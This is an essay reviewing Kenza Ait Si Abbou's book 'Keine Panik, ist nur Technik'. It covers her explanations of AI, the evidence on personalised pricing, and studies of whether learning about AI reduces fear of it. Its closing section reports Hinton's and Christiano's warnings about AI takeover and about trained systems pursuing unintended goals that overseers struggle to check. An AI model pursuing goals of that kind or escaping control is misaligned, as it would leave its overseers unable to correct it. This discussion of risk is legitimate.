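# Kenza Ait Si Abbou's "Keine Panik, ist nur Technik" (2020): a popular German book on AI and the fear of it

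## The book, its author and its reception in Germany

*Keine Panik, ist nur Technik* ("Don't panic, it's only technology") is a popular introduction to artificial intelligence (AI) by Kenza Ait Si Abbou, a Moroccan-born engineer who works in Germany. The Munich publisher Gräfe und Unzer published it in German in August 2020, in print and as an e-book. AI here means software that does tasks people think need human intelligence, such as recognising speech or sorting text. Ait Si Abbou argues that people fear AI largely because they do not know how it works, so a good explanation ought to calm them. Her other main claim is that people have to answer for what the machines do, because people build and train them.

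Ait Si Abbou wrote the book for readers with no technical background, people "who don't really have anything to do with the subject", as she told the online literary magazine poco.lit. in the interview *Everyone shares the responsibility of reducing the unconscious bias in artificial intelligence*. She said that AI is going to change every profession and that people who learn about it early can prepare better. She added that far too many people still think of AI as remote from their own lives. The book's title addresses a slightly different problem, since people who think AI is remote are unlikely to panic about it. Both kinds of reader no doubt existed in 2020, and the book has to serve both.

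Ait Si Abbou wrote the foreword in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, while offices were moving to video calls. The book came out more than two years before ChatGPT, so those readers had earlier kinds of AI in mind. The AI that most Germans knew they were using was a voice assistant such as Alexa or Siri. Much more of it ran unnoticed in spam filters and phone keyboards.

### A parenting guide for machines

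Gräfe und Unzer is best known for cookbooks and advice books, and it marketed this book as something similar. The publisher's blurb calls it a "lockerer Erziehungsratgeber", roughly a relaxed parenting guide, for getting machines to do what we want at last. The comparison fits, because Ait Si Abbou gives people duties towards machines much as a parenting guide gives parents duties towards children. The rest of the blurb is less reassuring than the title. It starts with computer codes that are everywhere and "see us" although we cannot see them, then turns to our mistrust of their power. Only after that does it tell readers that learning the machines' language is no witchcraft and is even fun.

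Ait Si Abbou keeps to that light tone. She addresses her readers with the informal plural *ihr* and asks them, just before the first chapter, to close their eyes and imagine they are seven years old. There are no formulas anywhere, because many people dislike mathematics. She would like a knowledge of code to become as ordinary as a perfect risotto recipe or the ability to mend a bicycle puncture. Much of the first chapter follows her through a working day with a phone, a four-year-old son and a disrupted underground line, and her digressions are domestic as well. To show that laziness can be a source of invention, for instance, she tells the history of the mop. The English, she writes, fixed worsted yarn to a pole in the fifteenth century to clean the decks of their ships, while housewives went on scrubbing floors on their knees until the middle of the twentieth. Then a Spaniard, Manuel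 Jalón Corominas, patented and sold the version with a bucket and wringer. (She has the story from flatmates in Valencia who came from the same region as Corominas and were proud of it.)

German has separate masculine and feminine words for most occupations, and Ait Si Abbou mixes them without comment. Her sentence about the fight against the pandemic, for example, includes female doctors, programmers and journalists alongside male politicians and sociologists.

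In the foreword, Ait Si Abbou also outlines the book. She begins with the places where AI already turns up in daily life. She then explains how people program machines, intelligent or not, covering the language of machines, algorithms, and models (simplified versions of a complicated reality that a computer can work with). Next she covers the main methods of machine learning and their practical uses in job hunting, health care (with Covid-19 as the topical example), farming, environmental research and finance. She then discusses the risks, including discrimination and what she calls "Weiße-Männer-KI" (white men's AI), which leads her to call for more mixed development teams. She ends by asking how everybody, computer scientist or not, can help to build the right future.

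Four recurring terms need defining. An algorithm is a fixed series of instructions that a computer follows to reach a result. Machine learning means setting a program's behaviour by adjusting it to examples instead of writing every rule by hand. Those examples are called training data. In a case that Ait Si Abbou uses, they are many thousands of pictures of skin changes, each with its diagnosis, from which a program learns to tell the benign from the malignant. A neural network is a machine-learning system made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells.

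The order of topics reflects Ait Si Abbou's view that people must understand how the machines work before they can really follow the argument about them. In the foreword she concedes that AI has risks and raises ethical questions, and she promises not to hide them. This order is reasonable for a textbook, but a reader who gives up on a popular book two thirds of the way through may have met many useful applications and very little about discrimination. It is harder to judge how much weight the later chapters give to each without the full book, because the free extract contains only the foreword and the opening of the first chapter. For the rest, people who have not bought the book have to rely on the plan in the foreword and her interviews.

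### From the workshop to the book

The book grew out of workshops that Ait Si Abbou held for adults and children without technical training. The foreword opens with one of them, for children aged six to twelve. She and a colleague had organised it with the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin centre for research on the digital society, and Stefania Druga, a researcher at the University of Washington. While at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Druga had founded Cognimates, a free platform on which children can program robots. The children at the workshop played with small, toy-like robots, some of them connected to Alexa, and scientists were there to explain how to program them.

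At such sessions she answered questions and talked at length with the participants about their fears, which by her account were always smaller afterwards. She came away wanting to explain AI's methods simply and entertainingly to readers who would be put off by equations, which was difficult because AI relies on a great deal of mathematics and statistics.

As a small girl, Ait Si Abbou (Ait Si Abbou Lyadini in the longer form of her surname) liked sums and asked her mother to write out equations for her to solve, she recalls on her website, *I am Kenza*. Her school in Morocco taught mathematics and physics very well but had no computer room. Programming was new to her when she enrolled in telecommunications engineering in Valencia, with a focus on electrical engineering, and she knew circuit boards only from broken televisions and mixers in the rubbish. She had chosen the degree because she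 liked mathematics and wanted decent prospects in a growing industry. She dates her enthusiasm to a lecture in autumn 2001, when a professor named Emilio Soria explained neural networks. She writes that she felt then, for the first time, that she had picked the right subject.

She went on to study in Berlin. DIGITAL X's *Kenza Ait Si Abbou*, a speaker biography for a business event, gives her subject there as business engineering, while Startupnight's *Kenza Ait Si Abbou Lyadini*, written for another event, lists a master's degree in project management. These may well be the same degree. She then studied Chinese in China, and she has worked in all three countries. According to the University of Potsdam's *Kenza Ait Si Abbou*, she speaks seven languages.

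When the book appeared, Ait Si Abbou was senior manager for robotics and AI in the corporate IT department of Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecommunications company, where she and her team built AI systems for the whole group. In the first chapter, the finance department e-mails her for advice, and she is pleased because accountants mostly keep their data in a structured form, which suits AI.

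On her website, Ait Si Abbou Lyadini describes a talk she gave as part of her work, in which she tried to inspire the audience to adopt robotic process automation, software that takes over repetitive office tasks. Somebody said that she made it all look good, but that this technology could replace them, and asked what they were supposed to do then. She realised she was poorly prepared for the question, because her studies had taught her how to build an intelligent machine but none of the psychology she needed to answer it. She writes that from then on she paid more attention to what technology does to people's lives.

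The story is to her credit. It also shows that the person telling readers not to panic was paid to build the technology and to win people over to it. Her job gave her knowledge of how a large company uses AI and a reason to want the public calm, but neither proves her right or wrong.

She later became director of client engineering at IBM for Germany, Austria and Switzerland. In September 2023, according to AIDAQ's *Kenza Ait Si Abbou*, she joined the board of the logistics company Fiege as chief technology officer. She now runs her own consultancy, Scailers, which helps companies introduce AI. Two more books followed, the children's book *Meine Freundin Roxy* (2022), about taming robots, and *Menschenversteher* (2023), about machines that read human emotions. *Keine Panik, ist nur Technik* was jokingly presented as a guide to bringing up machines, and the blurb on jpc's page for *Menschenversteher*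 continues the joke by describing that book as a "Beziehungsratgeber", a guide to having a relationship with them.

### Reception

Most of what turns up online about *Keine Panik, ist nur Technik* is promotional material, such as speakers' biographies, event pages and booksellers' copy. It is good enough for dates and job titles but worthless as criticism.

The poco.lit. interviewer introduces the book as a basic explanation with "a touch of humour and examples from everyday life" but does not discuss whether the explanations succeed. The conversation is mainly about prejudice in software, because the magazine's publishers were building a translation tool to recognise politically sensitive terms and were talking to experts on language and AI. They were frustrated with programs that almost always translated the English word "scientist" into the masculine German form. The interview shows that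 the book, or at least its author, had reached people who cared about language and discrimination and had no special interest in engineering, but not what a sceptical reader made of the humour or whether somebody who knew nothing about machine learning understood it better after reading the book.

Most of the honours in these years went to Ait Si Abbou rather than to her books. The business magazine *Capital* named her in its "top 40 under 40" in Germany in 2020, and the newspaper *Handelsblatt* named her a "thought leader of transformation" in 2021. Of her books, *Menschenversteher* was the one nominated for the German business book prize.

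DIGITAL X and Startupnight both call *Keine Panik, ist nur Technik* a SPIEGEL bestseller, meaning that it has appeared on one of the sales lists published by the magazine *Der Spiegel*. The speakers' agency Leading Minds does the same in *Kenza Ait Si Abbou Lyadini*, while AIDAQ applies the label to the author. These four sources probably amount to little more than one independent source, because the DIGITAL X and Leading Minds texts are nearly the same, word for word in places, and biographies of this kind usually start from a text that the speaker supplies. None of the four gives the list, the rank, the week or a sales figure. A University of Potsdam biography from Ait Si Abbou's Telekom years mentions the book without calling it a bestseller, but I would not make much of that omission, because the biography is only a few lines long.

 

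In its issue of 6 August 2020, the trade paper that printed the *Spiegel* lists ranked the books that had earned the most in July across Germany, Austria and Switzerland (buchreport, 2020). The philosopher Richard David Precht's book on AI, *Künstliche Intelligenz und der Sinn des Lebens* ("Artificial intelligence and the meaning of life"), came fourth. Nonfiction sales in Germany were also recovering. They were 5 per cent higher than in the previous July, after falling more than 10 per cent in the first half of the year. Ait Si Abbou's book therefore reached the shops at a good moment, when German readers had just shown that they would pay 20 euros for a book about AI.

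The book could quite plausibly have made one of the lists under those conditions. *Der Spiegel* publishes several bestseller lists, and a book that spent one week near the bottom of a more specialised list gets the same label as one that led the nonfiction list for months. So far, the claim that *Keine Panik, ist nur Technik* is a bestseller comes only from its author and the people who book her as a speaker.

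## How the book explains AI, algorithms and data

In the first chapter, Ait Si Abbou describes a working day on which, as an experiment, she tries to notice every piece of technology she uses between waking and going to bed. She does this because people stop thinking about a convenience by the second time they use it. Her examples include the alarm on her phone, a birthday message, a full inbox, a watch that reminds her to breathe and a search for Easter flights over dinner.

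Her readers will therefore have used the machines she describes. But she finds AI in almost all of them, and she seldom distinguishes between programs that learn from examples and programs that follow rules somebody wrote. Programmers who train a system on examples may not know what it has learned, as they would if they had written its rules themselves. That difference deserves more attention in a book about people's responsibility for their machines.

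### Nerve cells and warm water

Ait Si Abbou first recalls the lecture in Valencia that won her over. Her professor started with nerve cells. A thought such as "I'm hungry" travels from cell to cell through chemical messengers and electrical impulses until the brain steers the body to the nearest snack machine. Since the 1940s, researchers had been trying to link simple units in a similar way so that together they could calculate any logical or arithmetic function. She compares this with Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines, which he modelled on birds, and with water-repellent glass inspired by the lotus flower.

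The lotus is a good comparison, because the glassmakers copied one useful property of the plant and left out the rest. A unit in an artificial neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. To train a network on the skin pictures in her example, developers compare its output for each picture with the doctor's diagnosis. They then shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. She calls this pattern processing "intuitive", which makes it sound more mysterious than it is, because the arithmetic is fixed. Developers do not, however, have to write down what a malignant mole looks like. She adds that a network recognises a pattern better with more practice. That is true up to a point, but a network trained too often on the same pictures can memorise them, so developers test it on pictures they have held back.

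Her other discovery as a student was fuzzy logic. A computer reduces everything to zeros and ones, current off or current on, and it had always bothered her to describe a colourful world in black and white. Fuzzy logic lets a programmer turn vague words like "very" or "a bit" into precise code, so that "The water is very warm" becomes "The water is 80 per cent warm and 20 per cent hot". She writes that Japanese engineers were already using the method in the 1980s to control trains on the automatic underground in Sendai.

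The percentages in fuzzy logic describe how well a word fits, though they are easy to misread as probabilities. Suppose a programmer decides that water counts as fully warm at 40 degrees and fully hot at 50, with an even change from one to the other. Water at 42 degrees is then 80 per cent warm and 20 per cent hot. The temperature is known, whereas an 80 per cent probability of being warm would mean that the water is either warm or hot and we do not know which. Ait Si Abbou blurs this distinction when she writes that fuzzy logic gives "maybe" an official place in electronics, since "maybe" expresses doubt and "fairly warm" does not. The computer also still uses zeros and ones, storing the value 0.8 as a string of them. In its basic form, fuzzy logic involves no learning, because people choose the temperatures and write the rules.

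### From "Kenya" to "Kenza"

Ait Si Abbou's first proper lesson of the day comes from a message to her friend Carlos in Valencia. Her phone switches to the Spanish keyboard when she opens the chat. When she types "feliz", it suggests "cumpleaños" (birthday) and suitable emojis. She explains that developers first trained the system on common word combinations, and that it then adapts to the phone's owner, so after a while it suggests different words to her than to her husband.

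Ait Si Abbou uses her own first name to show how phones have improved. Her first mobile phone, in 1999, kept changing "Kenza" to "Kenya", and she had to keep changing it back. Each new phone needed correcting for a shorter time, and her iPhone 8 needed only a few corrections. It is a charming way to measure progress, and readers with unusual names will recognise the problem. But solving it doesn't take much intelligence, since a program could just count how often its owner rejects "Kenya" and stop making the change after the third time.

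Jelbi, the Berlin transport company's app, raises the same problem in a stronger form. It combines underground trains, buses, ferries, scooters and hired bikes and cars, and works out the best connection and its price. Ait Si Abbou argues that pre-programmed systems cannot cope with current delays and cancellations, so the app must use AI. But in 1959 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published a plain algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network. If a train is late, the program runs the same steps again with a new travel time. A broad definition of AI could still include this. Machine learning is useful for a different job, such as predicting from past journeys how late the train will be.

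Registering for Jelbi is a better example of learning. Ait Si Abbou had to photograph her identity card, then her face, then both together, and she received confirmation within seconds. She is delighted, because registering with such services used to mean visiting an office that was open during her working hours. In her account, the software simply establishes that all three pictures show the same person. Face recognition generally works by turning each face into a list of numbers and measuring how close two lists are. Somebody has to set the limit for a match, and a stricter limit lets in fewer impostors but turns away more rightful owners. She is not worried about the stored pictures, because the company kept such records before AI and because she assumes that "a good German firm" obeys the data protection rules.

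### The spam filter, with the arithmetic

The best explanation in the opening chapter is that of the spam filter, because Ait Si Abbou shows an old method failing before she introduces the new one. The old rule moved any mail with "Lottogewinn" (lottery win) in the subject line to the spam folder and left the rest in the inbox. Senders then wrote "Lottopreis" (lottery prize) or "Lottoglück" (lottery luck) instead. Any list of forbidden words has this weakness, since senders can switch to a word that is not on it.

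Ait Si Abbou then says that today's filters use AI that reads the whole mail, understands it and classes it as important or as rubbish. In her account, they look for "Lotto", "Glückwunsch" (congratulations), "Geld" (money) and similar terms that "we" have taught the machine. This leaves out the most important step, which is learning from examples. If people taught the filter a list of words, it would be the old rule with a longer list. A learned filter uses thousands of mails that people have already sorted to calculate how strongly each word points to spam.

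The figures in this example are invented because the book gives none. An email provider has collected 1,000 spam emails and 1,000 wanted ones and counts the words in them.

| Word | Spam mails containing it | Wanted mails containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glückwunsch | 300 | 100 | 3 to 1 |
| Geld | 400 | 80 | 5 to 1 |

Before the program looks at the words, a new mail is as likely to be spam as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. The new mail contains both words, so the program multiplies their ratios, 3 × 5 = 15, and the odds of spam become 15 to 1. That is 15 chances in 16, or about 94 per cent.

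The multiplication is correct only if the two words occur independently of each other within each group. In that case, 30 per cent of the spam mails contain "Glückwunsch" and 40 per cent of those also contain "Geld", which makes 120 mails. Among the wanted mails, 10 per cent contain "Glückwunsch" and 8 per cent of those also contain "Geld", which makes 8, so the odds are again 15 to 1. In real mail the two words tend to occur together, for example when an aunt sends both congratulations and money. If 250 spam mails and 40 wanted ones contained both words, the odds would drop to about 6 to 1, or an 86 per cent probability of spam. Statisticians call this kind of filter "naive Bayes" because it assumes independence.

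The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one mail in ten is spam, the same two words give odds of 15 to 9 that this mail is spam, a probability of just under 63 per cent. Customers mind losing a real message more than seeing an occasional lottery scam, so a sensible provider would leave this mail in the inbox.

A new word such as "Lottoglück" no longer helps the sender much. The filter has no count for it yet, but the mail still contains words about congratulations and money. Once enough users have marked such mails as spam, the new word gets its own count without a programmer having to notice it. Senders can still add harmless words to lower the calculated odds of spam. The filter doesn't need to understand sentences for this calculation, although more modern filters do take account of how words fit together.

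Algorithms are often compared to recipes, which fits Dijkstra's method but not machine learning. In Wohnungswirtschaft heute's *Künstliche Intelligenz braucht menschliches Bewusstsein* (2021), an interview in a housing trade magazine, Frauke Schewe reminded Ait Si Abbou that she had made this comparison, and added that data would then be the ingredients. In machine learning, however, the ingredients change the recipe, as the mails did when they determined the ratios of 3 and 5. Ait Si Abbou came closer to this when she said that machines learn both from how people program them and from the data people train them with. She also warned that companies can do nothing with poor-quality data. If users sort their mail carelessly, for example, the counts will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

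### Do travel sites charge iPhone owners more?

Ait Si Abbou and her husband look for cheap flights to the Mediterranean, she on her iPhone and he on his iPad, but put off booking. Adverts for flights, hotels and hire cars appear on their screens for days, and by the time they settle on Valencia, the fares have gone up. She explains that the portals have detected how badly they want to go, and that Apple users can evidently afford to pay more than Microsoft users. She writes that only the AI hidden in all these portals makes such a crafty strategy possible, and that it is no coincidence if friends planning a holiday together each find a different price.

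She states all this as fact, but it is the weakest explanation in the chapter. Fares to Spain rise for everybody as Easter approaches and the cheap seats sell out. To show that the portal had raised the price for her in particular, she would have needed to compare it with the price someone else saw for the same flight at the same time.

For the European Commission's *Consumer market study on online market segmentation through personalised pricing/offers* (2018), test shoppers made such comparisons on 160 websites in eight countries, including sellers of airline tickets and hotel rooms. They found no consistent, systematic personalised pricing. Prices for identical products differed in only 6 per cent of cases, and the median difference was under 1.6 per cent. However, 92 per cent of the airline ticket sites changed the order of the results from one shopper to the next, so friends who compare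 the first offer on their screens may be looking at different flights. The study warns that pricing algorithms are hard to detect from outside, but British and French official investigations listed in a note for the OECD (2018) also found no evidence of personalised pricing.

The suspicion about Apple users had some basis. According to the survey *Web Tracking* (2015), Mac users saw adverts for more expensive hotels, which is different from paying more for the same room. In *An Empirical Study on Price Differentiation Based on System Fingerprints*, Hupperich, Tatang and colleagues (2017) tested whether prices depended on the device, using a program that could pose as 332 different devices. They ran it on four hotel sites and a car-hire site and collected more than four million prices. About 1.12 per cent of the results showed differences between devices, and the team found no systematic pattern.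 In a few cases the device seemed to matter, and switching from a Mac to an iPad changed prices by about 15 per cent on average. The customer's country made a clearer difference. For the same set of hotels, Booking.com's median price was about €77 for requests from Georgia and €109 for requests from the Netherlands.

None of those tests by Hupperich and colleagues covered flights. The most useful evidence on flights comes from Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2024), who worked with the data and internal models of a large US carrier. In *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, they report that separate departments feed their own inputs into a pricing rule of thumb. Olivia Natan told Walsh (2023), in *Researchers peer into the black box of airline pricing*, that many popular beliefs about finding cheaper tickets are wrong. According to a Gizmodo article quoted in beSpacific's *Airlines are not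 making flights more expensive by tracking your search habits*, the research found that total bookings on a flight affect the fare, but one person's interest does not. The study covers only one airline, and a portal such as Opodo could work differently. But Gizmodo also reports a comparison of normal and private browser windows, which showed the same fare 88 per cent of the time. The private window was cheaper in about 7 per cent of cases and more expensive in 5 per cent.

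The question was open again by 2026. Airlines now use AI to reprice seats in real time, which leaves fewer bargains on busy routes, according to *AI is coming for the cheap seats on busy flight routes* (Constantin, 2026). Such repricing can raise a fare without any knowledge of who is looking. On 28 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) ordered nine companies to explain whether and how they use personal data to set prices. They include Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber and Walmart, according to Airways' *FTC Demands Pricing Data From Delta, United and JetBlue*. The order is part of a study and does not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. Delta and JetBlue deny setting individual fares from personal data, and Delta says its AI trial only forecast demand and recommended adjustments to its analysts. Airlines have an obvious interest in making these claims, but the order requires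 them to hand over details of their tools and data. Ait Si Abbou may yet turn out to be right about some company, but rising demand is a much more likely explanation for the fare to Valencia.

Ait Si Abbou is more reliable on cookies, the small files in which websites store information about their visitors. Some are technically necessary, because without them a shopping basket would be empty by the next page. Statistics cookies record how people use a site. Marketing cookies deliver adverts and often pass information to other companies. She points out that Facebook's Like button does this too. She advises readers to leave the marketing boxes unticked and to look for the small settings button under the big green "accept".

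That is sensible advice, but her example of a user-friendly banner has the statistics box already ticked. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2019, in the Planet49 case, that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. Refusing cookies also does not always work. Fortune (2026) reports a California audit of more than 7,600 popular websites, in which 55 per cent set advertising cookies even after the user had rejected them. European sites may do better, but an unticked box does not prove that the cookies are off.

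### What a reader in 2026 has to add

The message to Carlos has become the most useful example in the chapter. A language model, the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that developers train on text to predict what comes next. Predicting "cumpleaños" after "feliz" is the same task on a tiny scale. Ait Si Abbou separates producing sensible sentences from understanding them, and considers understanding especially hard. Language models have made that division less clear, because a network has to capture a good deal of a text's meaning to predict how it continues.

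A model trained only to predict text would make a poor assistant. Given a question, it might well add three more questions, as on an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further by having people or other programs rate its answers, then adjusting the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. They also set it tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass a test. A phone keyboard that learns "Kenza" adapts to what its owner types, whereas a chatbot trained this way produces the kinds of answers that scored well in training, which may not be what its user needs.

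Developers now also let language models work as agents. The model proposes a step, such as searching a website or running a program. Other software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new text. This cycle can repeat for hours. The children in the Alexa workshop thought of a machine as something they tell what to do, but the user of an agent often gives it only a goal and leaves the steps to the model.

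The opening chapter's closest example of an agent is a refrigerator that Ait Si Abbou imagines while her son shouts for food. It plans tarte flambée for the next day, detects that there is no sour cream and orders some, because she has allowed it to buy anything under 20 euros. In 2020 she expected to wait a while for such a refrigerator. The spending limit is a rule of the old kind, as easy to read as the one about "Lottogewinn". How an agent shops within that limit depends on its training, so its owner cannot look it up in a list of rules.

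## Does understanding AI take away the fear of it?

Ait Si Abbou makes two claims against panic. The first is that people fear what they do not know, so explaining AI to them reduces their fear. The second is that what they learn is reassuring, because people program the machines and should have nothing to fear if they do it well. Researchers can test the first claim with questionnaires, but the second could be wrong even if the book calmed every reader.

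Ait Si Abbou's evidence about fear comes from her own workshops. In the foreword, she writes that participants no longer had images of the Terminator in their heads afterwards. A year later she told Wohnungswirtschaft heute that the fear itself was gone once people understood that AI was mathematics and statistics. Some had recognised a method or two from their student days, so they were probably better prepared than most of the public. She compared the experience to learning to use a new coffee machine.

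She also thinks the media make the fear worse. In *How to use AI properly* (2020), an interview with the German international broadcaster Deutsche Welle, she complained that articles about AI often come with dark pictures of menacing robots, although most commercial AI is only software. She wanted fewer reports about scandals and wrong decisions by machines. When a machine does go wrong, she said, journalists should explain the mechanism and how to avoid repeating the mistake.

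The complaint about robot pictures is fair, but most of the newspaper headlines she calls creepy in the foreword are about other things. One is about algorithms that make bad decisions about people's jobs and health insurance rates, and another is about AI surveillance at Berlin's Südkreuz railway station. Somebody who learns how face recognition works may stop imagining a robot policeman and still object to the cameras there. Ait Si Abbou admits in the same foreword that AI has risks, so she would presumably not call that objection panic.

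### What the children learned about Alexa

The book opens with the children's workshop because the children changed their minds there about whether Alexa was intelligent. Ait Si Abbou and the other organisers first asked them before they played with the robots. The children all said yes, because Alexa knew everything and could answer all their questions. After they had programmed some robots, they said no, "because I tell her what to do".

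Ait Si Abbou writes that the children were not afraid of the toy-like robots, so they had no fear to lose. Their second answer is also not obviously better than their first. A cook who follows orders can be intelligent, and the children had not programmed the part of Alexa that recognises speech. They had learned that a person gives the robot its instructions, but that does not settle whether Alexa is intelligent.

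Stefania Druga, who helped to organise the workshop, has studied such changes of mind more carefully, starting from a different worry. *Growing up with AI* (Druga, 2018) reports that children in earlier studies saw smart devices as friendly and trustworthy and sometimes even deferred to them when making decisions. Such children may need an explanation that makes them more suspicious.

Druga and Ko (2021), in *How do children's perceptions of machine intelligence change*, observed 52 children aged 7 to 12 at four after-school programmes in Massachusetts. Over four weeks the children trained one program to tell funny messages from serious ones and another to recognise the hand signs for rock, paper and scissors. They also built a program that switched lights on and off by voice. Before and after, they showed what they believed about Alexa and two robots by putting stickers next to statements.

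Snow prevented the last round of stickers at one site. At the other three, children became clearly less likely to think that a device would remember them. They also found the devices less friendly, but a difference of that size would occur by chance about 17 times in 1,000, above the limit of 10 that Druga and Ko had set because they were asking several questions. More children denied that the devices were smarter than them, but this shift was not statistically significant. There was no comparison group, and nobody asked the children about fear.

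The children's comments do support part of Ait Si Abbou's account. Those who believed that somebody had programmed a device were more sceptical of its intelligence. One six-year-old said, "I didn't really know computers got taught."

In other workshops, opinions moved the opposite way. Van Brummelen, Tabunshchyk and Heng (2021), in *Alexa, Can I Program You?*, taught 47 American pupils aged 11 to 18 to program their own functions for Alexa over five days of video calls. Afterwards the pupils felt closer to Alexa and rated it as more intelligent, at 6.0 on a seven-point scale, up from 5.6. They had already rated it as fairly safe and trustworthy, and neither rating changed significantly. In *A is for Artificial Intelligence*, a study of preschool children by Williams, Park and Breazeal (2019), views differed by age. After working with robots, the younger children saw them as toys that were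 smarter than themselves, while the older ones saw them more as people who were less smart than themselves. Teaching children to program a machine evidently does not shift their opinion of it in any one direction.

### Fear before and after a course

A proper test would measure people's fear before and after explaining AI to them, ideally alongside a second group who got no explanation. *The impact of AI integration in project preparation in education course* measured anxiety about AI in 34 trainee teachers before and after a course. Average anxiety was practically unchanged, at 3.69 before and 3.74 after, and worry about AI replacing workers hardly changed either. With so few people, the study could have missed a fall of about 0.3 points, but not the complete disappearance of fear that Ait Si Abbou describes. However, the course brought AI into the trainees' project work, and people can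 use AI without learning much about how it works.

A university course in creative media supports Ait Si Abbou's view better. In *SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course* (2025), researchers interviewed students who had feared at the start that AI would take their jobs. One of them said at the end that "understanding it has made me fear it less". But the evidence is what a few students told their interviewers, and people who have just finished a course may be inclined to say that it helped.

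Surveys of nursing students show a similar pattern. *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* found that students with more AI literacy, meaning they knew enough about how AI works to use and judge it, reported less anxiety. The researchers warn that this does not prove that teaching would reduce anxiety, because they surveyed everyone only once. In *Latent profile analysis of artificial intelligence anxiety among undergraduate nursing students*, those who had taken AI courses were less likely to belong to the most anxious group, though anxious students may avoid such courses. Course-takers were not significantly less likely to belong to the moderately anxious group, whose members worried mainly about how hospitals would install and configure the equipment. General AI courses seldom cover that, so they offered little to ease this worry.

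*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) includes a study in which 1,000 people took a 17-question test on AI and rated how much they feared, for example, that AI would turn against humans or make them obsolete. For each additional correct answer, fear averaged 0.09 points lower on a seven-point scale. Someone with 15 correct answers would therefore be, on average, 0.45 points less afraid than someone with 10.

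Ait Si Abbou is right that people who know more about AI tend to fear it less. But judging by the published figures, test scores account for only about 1 per cent of the differences in fear between people, so two people who know equally much about AI can still differ widely in how much they fear it.

The people with lower scores were also more open to using AI, even though they feared it more. Tully and colleagues found the same openness in a sample of 1,006 people representative of the US population. Those who knew less were more willing to let AI, instead of a human, create a recipe or suggest what to do on a date. Tully and colleagues suggest that people who have no idea how a program can come up with a funny story find it magical, and that this awe makes them want to use it. For tasks that do not seem to need human qualities, participants who knew more about AI were keener to use it.

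Most people wrongly expect those who know more about AI to be keener on it. When Tully and colleagues asked 36 senior managers at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose the more knowledgeable ones. Ait Si Abbou seems to make a similar assumption when she says that people who understand something small about AI become keener to understand more. She may well be right about that, but readers who come to agree with her publisher that the machines' language is no witchcraft may lose some of their enthusiasm for AI along with some of their fear. That would be a respectable result for a book meant to help people judge the technology, though perhaps an awkward one for Ait Si Abbou, whose job was to win colleagues over to it.

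### What experts worry about

If knowledge removes fear, the people who know most about AI should be the calmest about it. The Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Pew found the experts among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

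| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Very worried about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Very worried about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Very worried about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 55% | 57% |

The experts were much calmer than the public on the general question, but they differ from the public in more than knowledge. They chose to work on AI, and 76 per cent of them expected it to benefit them personally, compared with 24 per cent of the public. It is easier to be relaxed about a technology when your salary depends on it. Among the experts, 53 per cent of the men but only 30 per cent of the women were more excited than concerned. All of them worked on AI, so a lack of familiarity can hardly explain that gap.

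The experts were about as worried as the public about inaccurate information and bias. But 62 per cent of them expected fewer jobs for lorry drivers over the next 20 years, compared with 33 per cent of the public. Expertise seems to change which dangers people take seriously. The results describe only the experts who answered, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession well enough to adjust for those who did not.

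Outside the United States, public attitudes fit Ait Si Abbou's view fairly well. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across 25 countries, people with less education and those who used the internet less often were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited, as were older people and women. These groups overlap, and an older worker with few qualifications may understand a new technology and still have good reasons to worry about it.

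### "We program the machines"

In the foreword, Ait Si Abbou says that probably the most important point is that we humans program the machines. She says that if we do our job well, we should not have to fear anything, and then rightly asks what doing it well would mean. Her reassurance depends on the answer, because a worried reader wants to know whether anybody can do the job well. Without an answer, her claim is nearly true by definition, since after any disaster we could say that somebody had not done the job well.

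Ait Si Abbou went further in the 2021 interview with Wohnungswirtschaft heute. She said that machines do only what we have taught them, knowingly or not. We knowingly teach them the task and how to solve it, but they also learn things without our noticing, through the way we program and the training data, much as children pick up habits their parents never meant to pass on.

This describes a hand-written program quite well. But a program trained on examples can produce the result its developers asked for in a way that none of them chose or would have allowed.

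Some of the people who understand AI best are alarmed by it. Geoffrey Hinton is a pioneer of neural networks, the subject that won Ait Si Abbou over as a student. Paul Christiano developed the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that both spoke in Toronto in November 2026, where Christiano said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) explains in *Driverless* that by a takeover he meant AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots". Anybody who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

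Their argument starts from the ratings. Hinton pointed out that a system whose answers people like is not necessarily pursuing the goals people intended. This matters more as systems become more capable, because their work becomes harder for people to check. Hinton compared a human supervising a much more intelligent machine to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult, whereas Ait Si Abbou's parenting guide for machines puts people in the role of the parents.

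Unfamiliarity with AI cannot explain Hinton's and Christiano's fear of it, though they could still be wrong about the future. Hinton says he assumed for most of his career that it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people, so even he has misjudged the technology once.

Sarah Spiekermann, who writes on digital ethics, thinks that Hinton and the others who warn about AI misunderstand the mind. In *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025), an interview with the Austrian news magazine Profil, she argued that they rely on a partly refuted theory that the brain works like a neural network. She said that hardly anybody believes dead matter could make itself independent and become conscious. That is a good objection to anyone who expects machines to become conscious, but it does not answer the argument from training, because a system can pursue the wrong goal without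 being conscious, just as a badly set thermostat can overheat a room.

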